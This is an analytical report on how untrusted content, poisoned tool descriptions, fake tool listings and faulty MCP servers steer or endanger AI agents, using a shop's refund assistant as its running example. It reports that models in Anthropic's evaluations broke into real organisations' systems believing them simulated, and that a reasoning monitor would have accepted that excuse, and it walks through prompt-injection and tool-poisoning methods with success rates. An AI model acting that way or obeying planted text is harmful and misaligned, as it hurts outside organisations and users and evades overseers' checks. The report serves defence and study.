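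They tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful variant. In the harmful variants, the agent saved a file in the wrong folder, the tool sent undisclosed statistics about confidential code, or the agent published a project with a secret key in it. The combined method decided all six cases correctly, and code analysis alone decided five correctly. A fixed sandbox around the whole tool server got three right, the same as using no protection and allowing everything.

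Six cases are enough to demonstrate the idea but too few to estimate how often it would fail. The prototype also assumed that someone had already written a correct policy for each situation, and it handled only tools written in the programming language Rust. The analysis does not cover shell commands, databases or web services that a tool calls. A full version would also need proof that the supplier's server runs the same code that the analyser checked. So the objection can be answered if a tool's supplier cooperates, but users of closed tools still have to trust the description.

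### Live results and permitted mistakes

The shop's log contains identical calls at 09:12 and 16:02, but the first repaid a customer and the second overpaid him. Even the effect of `issue_refund` depends on the state of the shop's records as well as the call. This weakens the argument only slightly, because the shop controls those records and can look up their earlier state.

A log that records only calls is less useful to an auditor when a tool returns live content from outside. The log of a Monday `fetch` call still shows the same address on Friday, but the page may have changed since, and the Monday version may have led the model to its next call. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists structured tool interfaces and transaction logs among the defences for agents. It also lists untrusted tool outputs among the weaknesses,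 and an auditor cannot examine those outputs if the log holds only the calls.

Developers can save every result next to its call, so the auditor has the page as the model received it, even if the site later deletes it. But the log is then full of customers' personal data. Natanzi and Tang count logs among the places where private data can leak and identify insiders' abuse of logs as a threat.

Saved results do not show what a call changed on someone else's system. If the agent submits a form, the developer can save the confirmation page but not the other company's database. Adam and colleagues face a related problem when they restrict network access by domain. Reading a post and publishing one may use the same domain, so their prototype has to block harmless requests along with risky ones.

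Permitted calls can still be mistakes, even when the record of them is complete. Suppose order 58391, for which the assistant paid 100 euros at 15:31, had cost 10 euros. The payment would still have complied with all three parts of the rule. To find the error, the auditor needs the price from the result of `look_up_order`. The auditor also needs the customer's message, because the customer may have asked about a different parcel or only wanted to know when the order would arrive.

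The shop can turn some of these comparisons into rules, such as capping each refund at the order's price, but others need a person. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. The shop might require an employee to read the message and the order record before approving any refund above 60 euros. Adam and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests stop paying attention to them, so the shop would have to require approval for only a small share of calls.

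Anthropic's experience suggests that a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to why it made a call. In July 2026, the company wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation, as their reasoning often stated. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. In the most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A cap on refunds applies whatever the model's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't get around it.

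### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic found those incidents by auditing old records. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026. A transcript records a run as text, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest from April. It had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

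The evidence had therefore existed for up to three months. Anthropic later said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Small samples are likely to miss rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If a reviewer picked 1 percent of the runs at random, for example, the chance of including at least one of the six would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 percent. Picking 10 percent of the runs would raise that chance to about 47 percent, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

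The July scan missed an incident because Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

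Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, including training runs, logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could have run a search this large, and a January incident had still gone undiscovered until August.

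The first scan missed the January case because everyone involved believed that these environments were sealed, so Anthropic had no reliable list of which runs had been online. A single gateway that recorded every outgoing connection could have provided that list. Anthropic conceded that it and the company that built the tests could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The format of the records also made the review harder. A program can decide whether a refund in the shop's log broke the rule. But a mechanical search for network addresses could only narrow down Anthropic's transcripts, and a model had to judge the remaining 9.2 million. Reviewers also had no explicit boundary to check against, because the instructions for the four tests didn't state which systems were off limits.

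Anthropic now does some of the checking before an action runs. A new classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviors seen in the incidents, but this was the company's own test on cases it already knew about. A classifier can misclassify a new case, whereas the shop's code only compares two numbers.

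Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases of unauthorised conduct on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

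Even when code enforces firm limits, somebody has to read the log. If nobody at the shop read it for, say, 30 days, customers making false claims could take 500 euros a day, or 15,000 euros in total, without any payment breaking the limits.

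## How untrusted content steers a model

The shop's refund limits cap its losses, but they don't stop a stranger from steering the model towards a refund. How easily a stranger can do that depends on what the model reads.

### One sequence of text

The model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the results of earlier tool calls as one long text. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a tool's result. But the markers are also tokens, and their influence depends on training, so nothing guarantees that a sentence in a tool result will affect the model less than one from the developer.

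Databases once had a similar weakness. If a program pasted a customer's name into a query, a "name" containing query language could change what the query did. Programmers solved this by sending the name separately, so that the database never reads it as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers also cannot simply train it to ignore every instruction in a tool result, because a manual or an email from the user's manager is useful mainly for the instructions in it.

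Suppose someone writes in the delivery note on order 58213 that the shop has already approved a full refund. `look_up_order` returns the note with the price, and the model may mistake it for the shop's decision and call `issue_refund`. Both tools work as designed, and both calls follow their schemas.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of this kind of attack, which they called indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user typing into the system. They showed that an attacker without access to the system can leave text where the model will later retrieve it, and they compared processing such text to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then used GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built themselves. They also noted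 that an attacker might not need to script each step, since a model given only a goal could work out some of the steps itself.

Web pages are only one route for an attack. An attacker can also email someone whose assistant reads the inbox, plant text in code that other programmers import, or slip a document into a collection that a model searches offline. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on the tool layer to one cause, which amounts to trusting content as if it came from someone entitled to give orders. No second person checked Chu's classification of the papers, so the claim that every attack shares this cause deserves some caution.

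### Who can write what the model reads

A schema restricts what the model sends to a tool, but often not the text that comes back. The two-tool assistant is still harder to reach than the staff browser, for several reasons:

| | Two refund tools | Open browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the model reads | The customer, and anyone who fills in a field of the order | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one |
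| How much they can write | As much as the field allows | Whole pages, with links to more |
| Whether a person would see it | Yes, if staff see the same record | Not necessarily |
| What the model can do once steered | Look up orders and pay refunds within the limits | Whatever the browser session allows |

These advantages come from the shop's data and limits, and not every constrained tool shares them. A tool called `read_inbox()` that takes no arguments can be called in only one way, so by the earlier measure its calls carry 0 bits to an outsider. But anyone who knows the email address can put text in front of the model, so the tool is as open as a browser in terms of who can write what the model reads. Tools from outside suppliers add another possible author, because their descriptions can also contain planted instructions, which is known as tool poisoning.

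The risk also depends on the type of each returned field. A price or a status from a fixed list can't contain a sentence, so only the free-text note in the order record can carry an instruction. Refund decisions rarely require the note, so the shop could leave it out of the result.

Limiting a field's length offers less protection if the model can fetch more text. Greshake and colleagues described staged attacks in which a small piece of planted text directs the model to a longer one elsewhere. The refund assistant cannot fetch the longer text, but a one-line comment under a product could be enough to start such an attack on a model with a browser.

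People often can't see the content a model receives. Greshake and colleagues found that text on a web page could influence Bing Chat in the browser's sidebar even when it was invisible to the user, and they also hid instructions in an image. A website can also serve AI visitors a different page from the one people see. The Hacker News described an attack, devised by the security company SPLX, in which a site checks how a visitor's software identifies itself and serves a separate version to the crawlers of ChatGPT and Perplexity. Website owners have long deceived search engines in the same way to improve their rankings.

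If a site shows a model different content from what it shows people, an auditor who reopens the page in an ordinary browser will see nothing wrong. Only a saved copy of what the model received can reveal the deception. A cached web doesn't necessarily help, because the site may recognise the crawler that collects the stored pages. A page can also mislead the user without containing any instructions. If it lists a false price or a false product recall, the model can repeat it faithfully, and a filter that looks for planted commands won't catch it.

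Once an attacker can influence a model, the actions available to the model determine how much damage the attacker can do. In an article about its defences against prompt injection, Anthropic says browser agents are exposed partly because they can take so many different actions. The Hacker News reported that the security company hCaptcha tested browser agents on 20 common kinds of online abuse. The agents attempted nearly every malicious request, and most failures occurred because the product lacked some technical ability. The requests came from users, not web pages, but the results suggest that a missing capability can stop an action the model would not have refused.

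### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers have built separate benchmarks for agents with tools and agents with browsers. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases for agents with tools. The agents work in simulations of office work, banking, travel booking and team chat, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email or in a file. A program then checks the simulation's final state to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money.

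AgentDojo also gives the model each attacker's goal as a direct user request. Without this check, a low attack success rate could mean either that the model didn't follow the planted instructions or that it followed them but couldn't carry them out.

*InjecAgent* (2024) is another benchmark for agents with tools. According to *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), it has 1,054 test cases of two kinds. In "direct harm" cases, the attacker wants the agent to use a tool that immediately hurts the user. In "data stealing" cases, the agent has to obtain private data and then send it to the attacker. An enhanced setting strengthens the attacker's text with a standard addition. *System-Level Defense* gave the agents two extra tools to choose from, because a model might pick the attacker's tool even when no attacker had written anything, and that error would otherwise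 count as a successful attack.

The WASP benchmark (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether browser agents follow planted instructions. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP as finding attack success rates of 16 to 86 percent on mainstream web agents, and cites two other studies, WIPI and EIA, as finding private-data leaks at rates of up to 70 percent. The WASP range counts agents that began to follow the planted instruction. Far fewer completed the attacker's goal, partly because the agents of the time were not good enough at using websites. A more capable model that was equally susceptible would be more dangerous.

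Tool benchmarks and browser benchmarks use different tasks, models, attack texts and definitions of success, so the difference between their rates does not measure how much risk browsing adds. The benchmarks have also aged. AgentDojo described its attacks as relatively simple, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Claude models now score near the maximum on most public tests of this kind. High scores against familiar attacks are little evidence of how a model will handle new ones.

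### Rates from system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic published injection rates for several kinds of access. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered connectors, which link the model to outside apps, and gave a single score against known attacks. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark.

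Anthropic's Opus 5 card, published on 24 July 2026, reports on coding, graphical computer use and browsing separately. The table shows results for models that reason before acting, without extra safeguards. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Computer use, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Browsing, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
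|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 | 0.54%, 1 | 3.70%, 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 | 7.14%, 7 | 31.5%, 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 | 2.25%, 4 | 0.93%, 9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 | 0.82%, 4 | 29.7%, 71 |

Browsing has the highest rate for three of the four models, but the columns are not directly comparable. For coding, an automated attacker called Shade, built by the security company Gray Swan, practised on earlier models and then attacked the new ones in the same scenarios. For computer use, Shade optimised its attacks against the test cases. For browsing, professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic picked environments where the model was certain to see them. Ten attacks written by experts may well succeed more often per attempt than 200 automated ones, whichever tool the model is using.

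Coding agents also have a command line, which gives them some of the broadest access. The planted text seldom changed what the model did in these tests, but the low rates don't measure how much harm a successful attack would do. None of the three columns covers anything as narrow as the refund assistant. A fair test would give the same model the same task and the same hostile text, once through a fixed tool and once through a browser. The Opus 5 card contains no such test, and the other companies in VentureBeat's comparison reported too few kinds of access to provide one.

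The closest equivalent is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. It has 28 scenarios, including coding, graphical computer use and other tool use, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker has a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0 percent chance with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances are 3.1 and 20.0 percent. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, where safeguards may have been active.

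These results pool the different kinds of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was less resistant on a Gray Swan benchmark than Anthropic's larger current models, and that most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use. This gives some support to the view that models are easier to steer through a screen than through structured results, though the scenarios for the two still differ.

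Safeguards change the results more than the kind of access does. Anthropic's probes, which are classifiers that scan tool results for planted text, lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5 to 0.18 percent in coding and 0.25 percent in computer use. In the browser tests, Anthropic used auto mode, which combines probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous calls. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in these tests, and the number of scenarios in which attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded fell from 81 to one.

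The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the zero rate a big deal because OpenAI had conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The rate depends on auto mode, since attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without it. The sample of 129 scenarios is also limited. If they were randomly selected from the situations browser agents encounter, a true failure rate of 2.3 percent of scenarios would produce no failures about one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

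### From one attempt to many

Repeated attempts can give an attacker a high chance of success even when each attempt rarely works. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With p = 0.002 and the same number of attempts, it is about 18 percent.

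The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and Anthropic's figures show that this assumption can fail badly. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54 percent of computer-use attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, each scenario would have had a 66 percent chance of being broken within 200 attempts, and about 9 of the 14 scenarios would have been broken. Only one was. The rate corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, and all 15 came from that scenario, where 7.5 percent of the 200 attempts succeeded.

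An older model shows the same pattern, with higher success rates. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, 20 would almost certainly have been enough, but some situations were easy to exploit while others withstood all 200.

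Repeating identical text may gain an attacker very little. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models at temperature zero, where a model chooses its most probable output, so a second identical run would usually end like the first. An attacker who can see the results and revise the text does better, because later attempts build on earlier ones. Anthropic's automated attackers work this way, and the company says the test deliberately favors them. A real attacker usually knows less about the target, and each failed attempt increases the chance of detection.

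The number of attempts also depends on who has to make them. To try 100 delivery notes on the refund assistant, a fraudster has to place orders, and the shop can close the accounts involved. On the open web, an attacker writes a page once, and every agent that reads it counts as an attempt. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1 percent chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect 100 successes. Many of the agents run the same model and may all obey the page or all ignore it, which makes the number of successes more variable but doesn't change the average.

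### The CAISI test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, attacked ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer and visit websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The testers first thought that other protections made them impossible to exploit. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that took over the agent itself, and the full chain succeeded about half the time.

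Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report, so the 50 percent figure applies only to the version before the fixes.

CAISI's test still shows why a success rate against known attacks can mislead. VentureBeat had reported that ChatGPT Agent blocked 95 percent of documented attacks, but CAISI used a new attack that combined weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in ordinary software. A benchmark that only plants text and records the model's calls would not have found it. For a constrained system, too, a low rate of successful injections doesn't guarantee that the code around the model is sound.

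### Open content without an attacker

Outside text may affect a model even if nobody has planted anything in it. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*) compared models without retrieval, models that could search Wikipedia, and models that could search the open web. The researchers tested four small open models (3 to 7 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using two sets of prompts about social bias and two about harmful requests.

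The retrieving models refused fewer of these prompts. Another language model scored the responses from 1 to 5 and rated theirs as more stereotyped and more harmful. The table averages the paper's results over all five models and the relevant prompt sets. The agents in the two web columns run on different software, and the first runs on the same software as the Wikipedia agent.

| | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web (Agno) | Open web (AutoGen) |
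|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused | 87% | 66% | 63% | 64% |
| Bias score, higher is better | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Safety score, higher is better | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Almost all of the decline in safety that Yu and colleagues report happens between no retrieval and Wikipedia access, so their figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that safety declines as access broadens. Moving from Wikipedia to the open web lowered refusal rates by at most another 3 percentage points and made no consistent difference to the scores. The web agent refused more often than the Wikipedia agent in seven of the 20 combinations of model and prompt set.

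In a further experiment with Llama 3.2, one of the small models, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop. Retrieving ten documents at each of four steps made things only slightly worse, and more accurate searches didn't restore the original behavior. On 250 harmless prompts, retrieval caused no significant change. Adding an instruction to consider ethics and safety helped partly, raising the average refusal rate to 75 percent for the agent with Wikipedia and 72 percent for the same agent with the web.

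The paper reports that agents with retrieval often behaved less safely than "uncensored" copies of the same models, which had been altered to remove the tendency to refuse. The comparison needs care because some of these copies still refused most of the prompts in one set of bias prompts, so they weren't very uncensored. Llama with Wikipedia refused 50 percent of that set, while its uncensored copy refused 74 percent and Mistral's refused 93 percent. On the harmful requests, the uncensored copies generally refused least.

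Replacing the web with a curated encyclopedia would therefore have done little to prevent this effect, at least with these models, though it would still make planted text less likely. Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on the much stronger models of 2026.

Yu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Retrieved text may make the model treat the request as a summarising job and pay less attention to whether it should answer. Or the agent's standing instructions, which tell it to search and then answer, may weaken its training to refuse. The second explanation would apply to more than retrieval. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) starts from several findings that agents comply with harmful requests that the same models refuse in a chat. To locate the cause, it examines a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals, and measures how each part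 of the agent's input strengthens or weakens that pattern. If the tool definitions are responsible, the refund assistant may have the same weakness, even though it never searches.

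## Attacks through the tools themselves

The shop wrote the definitions of its two refund tools, so it knows what text they add to the model's input. Suppose it now looks in a public catalogue for a ready-made tool that lets the assistant tell customers where a parcel is. Strangers can then attack the assistant through the tool's listing, description, later versions or code, even if none of the delivery notes the model reads contains malicious text.

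### Getting a bad tool chosen

A model with a few tools reads all their definitions. The definitions of thousands of tools would not fit in its input, so software first makes a shortlist, often of about five. The software converts the request and each tool's name and description into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and picks the tools whose numbers are closest to the request's.

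Early attacks targeted the model's choice from the shortlist. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes several in which an attacker keeps rewording a tool's name and description until models choose it over competing tools. The legitimate tools stay on the shortlist, so the model may still pick one of them.

Jawad and Brunel's own attack replaces the legitimate tools on the shortlist with fakes. A language model writes many fake tool descriptions close in meaning to the requests users are likely to make, and a program selects a small set that covers most of those requests. The attacker doesn't need to see the catalogue's search software or its legitimate tools. In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, an average of 145 fakes took all five places on the shortlist for 91 percent of new requests, and models chose a fake about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers added 200 fakes without tailoring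 the descriptions, models chose one at most 1 percent of the time.

Each attack targeted one of ten tasks, so 145 fakes hid the honest tools for one kind of request and not for the whole catalogue. An attacker can also manage with fewer, since 30 fakes were enough to hide every honest tool for 84 percent of requests. The researchers then tested six defences against 100 fakes, with GPT-4o choosing the tool:

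| Defence | Requests with only fakes on the shortlist | Requests where the model chose a fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Keyword search added | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Shortlist re-ranked for variety | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Ranking by reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0% | 41.4% |

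The filter failed because the fake descriptions contain no instructions. The limit per publisher worked best, and the remaining 41 percent is about what random choice would give when two of five tools are fakes. But all the fakes in this test came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill all five places again, and open catalogues typically require only a free account or a cheap web domain. The limit therefore needs publisher identities that are hard to fake.

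A developer can avoid the automatic search by giving the model a fixed list of hand-picked tools. The attacker then has to fool the developer, which may not be hard. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which many people struggled to recognise malicious servers.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Suppose the tracking tool's description also contains an instruction about refunds. The model reads it in every conversation, even when nobody asks about tracking, and may change the amount when it calls `issue_refund`. The tracking tool never runs, so a log of its calls won't reveal the attack. This is called tool poisoning, and restricting what the tracking tool can do doesn't prevent it.

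In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this attack works, using the definitions of 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers. For each test, they added one poisoned definition to a server's legitimate ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it made. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted.

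The attacks used three designs. In the first, the poisoned tool offers a common function and redirects the model to a different tool when the user asks for that function. This worked 36.7 percent of the time on average. In the second, the poisoned tool is described as a background check that applies whenever the user does something related, which worked 26.7 percent of the time. The third changes one argument in a call the user did ask for, as in the refund example, and was the most successful at 46.7 percent. This change may be hard for an overseer to notice because the model calls the right tool.

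The average success rate over 20 model configurations was 36.5 percent, ranging from 5.1 percent for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. (The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its counts for the three designs add up to 1,497.) Models almost never refused outright, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3 percent of cases. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the instruction, but in 18.9 percent it called the poisoned tool itself. With a real malicious server, that call would have run the attacker's code, so the success rate understates the danger.

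Turning on reasoning made all four Qwen3 models easier to attack. The attack success rate for the smallest rose from 14.0 to 41.8 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. That may no longer hold, since none of the models tested is newer than mid-2025 and developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions. However, a model that rarely follows instructions planted in web pages or emails may still follow those planted in tool descriptions. The researchers also took attack texts from InjecAgent, which plants them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. These texts almost never worked, even on a model that MCPTox's own descriptions often steered.

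Wang and colleagues suggest scanning descriptions for commands when a developer connects a server, and checking each call against the user's request. For a single tracking tool, the shop could more simply discard the supplier's description and write its own.

### Tools that change after approval

An MCP server sends its list of tools each time an agent connects, so the list can change after someone has reviewed it. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull.

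In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. One test recorded each tool's name and a hash of its schema (a short fingerprint that changes if the schema does), requested the list again after 30 seconds or after a tool call, and flagged any change the server hadn't announced. This test would have missed a server that waited a week before changing its tools. The paper found signs of tool poisoning on 47 servers, a count that combines this test with several others.

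In September 2025, the security company Koi reported an attack that used postmark-mcp, a package that let models send email through the mail service Postmark. After more than a dozen harmless versions, the package's publisher added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The tool still sent users' emails as intended. Comparing tool descriptions would not have revealed the change because it was in the code.

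Developers can protect themselves by installing one fixed version, checking its hash and reviewing each update before accepting it. The agent's software can also store a hash of each tool's full definition, including the description, and disable any tool whose definition changes until someone has reviewed it. Signed descriptions help less, because a signature proves only who published a text and that nobody altered it afterwards, and the publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version too.

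Staying on one version means missing any security fixes released later. It also protects only software that the shop runs itself. If the tracking tool runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace its code at any time, and the shop can only limit what data it sends there.

### Malicious code behind a harmless description

A malicious tool can do what its description promises while also doing something harmful. It normally receives only the parts of the user's conversation that the model passes as arguments. But a tool that runs on the user's machine usually has the agent's permissions, including access to files that store the agent's memory and passwords.

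*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) had coding models write such tools to test how well detectors find them. The tools covered 13 harmful behaviors, such as sending files to an outside server, deleting records, encrypting files and using up the processor. A checking program ran each new tool in a closed test environment to confirm that the harm occurred, and rejected tools too similar to earlier ones. The model tried again after each failure until there were 100 working tools for each behavior, or 1,300 in all. The researchers also inserted these harmful functions into 5,727 real tools from public catalogues. In 130 of those that they ran by hand, the original function and the harmful one both worked.

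The safety training of commercial models did not prevent this. A working malicious tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on average with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products, detected none of the 1,300 new tools and only four in a sample of 1,300 altered ones. Scanners designed for agent tools did better on some behaviors. Cisco's scanner caught at least 93 percent of the new tools that sent data to a remote server, misused passwords or downloaded programs, but none of those that tampered with databases, encrypted files or slowed the computer down.

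Hu and colleagues also combined six detectors and counted a tool as malicious if any of them flagged it. By their figures, the combination missed 26 percent of the new tools and 8 percent of the altered ones, while flagging about two thirds of 1,147 repositories of real tools that they treated as benign. They report an overall accuracy of 81 percent, which is lower than the 86 percent a scanner would have scored by flagging everything, because 86 percent of the test samples were malicious. If 1 percent of the repositories in a catalogue were malicious, reviewers would have to inspect roughly 660 of every 1,000 repositories to find about nine malicious ones.

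Limiting what a tool can do is more reliable, whatever its code contains. The shop can run the tracking tool in an isolated environment that holds none of the agent's files or passwords and can contact only the carrier. The shop can also cap the tool's processor time. The tool could still return a false delivery date or a sentence meant to steer the model.

### Ordinary faults behind a correct schema

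An honest developer can also write a dangerous server. If a tool's schema declares an argument as text and the server pastes that text into a command line, the computer may run part of it as a command. The same mistake can occur with file paths. A server that fetches any web address may also fetch one inside its own network, such as the address of an internal service that supplies passwords. This fault is called server-side request forgery. In all these cases, an attacker only needs to influence an argument, and the call still matches the schema.

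*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a tool for viewing and editing files that put the requested path into a command whenever the path led to a folder. Another tool fetched reports from a website and ran part of the site's reply as code, so whoever controlled that reply could control the server.

A stricter schema can prevent some of these faults. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a tool that took a project number from a web address without checking that it was a number, which let a caller reach files outside the intended folder. The refund tools accept only numbers for `order_id` and `amount`. If the code enforces that, neither argument can contain a command or a file path.

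Several surveys have counted faults in public MCP servers. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports the largest share, based on automated warnings that nobody had yet confirmed.

| Study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Code of 15,452 servers | 118 confirmed faults in 87 servers |
| Sun and colleagues | Code of 39,884 servers | 106 new faults, each confirmed by a test attack |
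| Padilla | 414 live servers | 68 faults reported to maintainers |
| *My Credentials, Please* | Code of 4,292 servers | 2,818 servers flagged for possible faults |

The share of affected servers is 0.6 percent in the first study and 66 percent in the last, largely because the studies count different things. Hou and colleagues' software flagged 424 servers, and human reviewers confirmed faults in only 87. Their figure is closer to a minimum, because they looked for certain kinds of fault and kept only those they could document for disclosure. The samples also don't represent the servers that companies rely on. In Padilla's survey, 42 percent of the servers found in one scan had disappeared three days later, so many of them were probably experiments.

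The studies also disagree about which faults are common. Of the 118 faults in Hou and colleagues' study, 111 let an attacker run code, five affected database queries and two let the server fetch internal addresses. Padilla's tests flagged 38 of 414 servers for running commands and 29, or 7 percent, for fetching internal addresses. *MCP-38* (2026) cites an industry estimate of up to 30 percent for the latter. The faults are often severe, possibly because these servers tend to have privileged access to files and databases. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 14 of its 24 confirmed faults as critical.

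Reading tool descriptions is a poor way to find faulty servers. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a scanner that relied mainly on these descriptions missed 95 of 130 faulty servers. Models sometimes prevent an attack by accident when they rewrite a strange argument into an ordinary one before calling the tool, but an automated search got past this by repeatedly revising its requests.

Developers can prevent most of these faults with established methods. The server should pass arguments separately from the command, accept only approved folders and addresses, and run under an account with few permissions.

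The permissions matter because a tool usually logs in to other services with a token, a secret string that carries certain rights. `issue_refund` needs a token that can pay refunds. If the developer reuses one that can also change the shop's bank details, the schema won't show it, and a fault in the server could give an attacker both rights. Padilla flagged 18 servers for exposing tokens or similar secrets. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers offered their tools to anyone, with no login. The shop should give each tool its own short-lived token, limited to one operation.

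### Extensions, sessions and browser flaws

A browser agent with no added tools has no tool catalogue for attackers to flood and no supplier's descriptions for them to poison. But browser extensions go through much the same stages as MCP tools. Someone publishes an extension in a store, a user approves its permissions, and later versions usually install automatically. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and published a version of its Chrome extension that could steal login sessions. An extension with access to every page can also change what the model reads. The shop can avoid these risks by giving the agent a browser without extensions.

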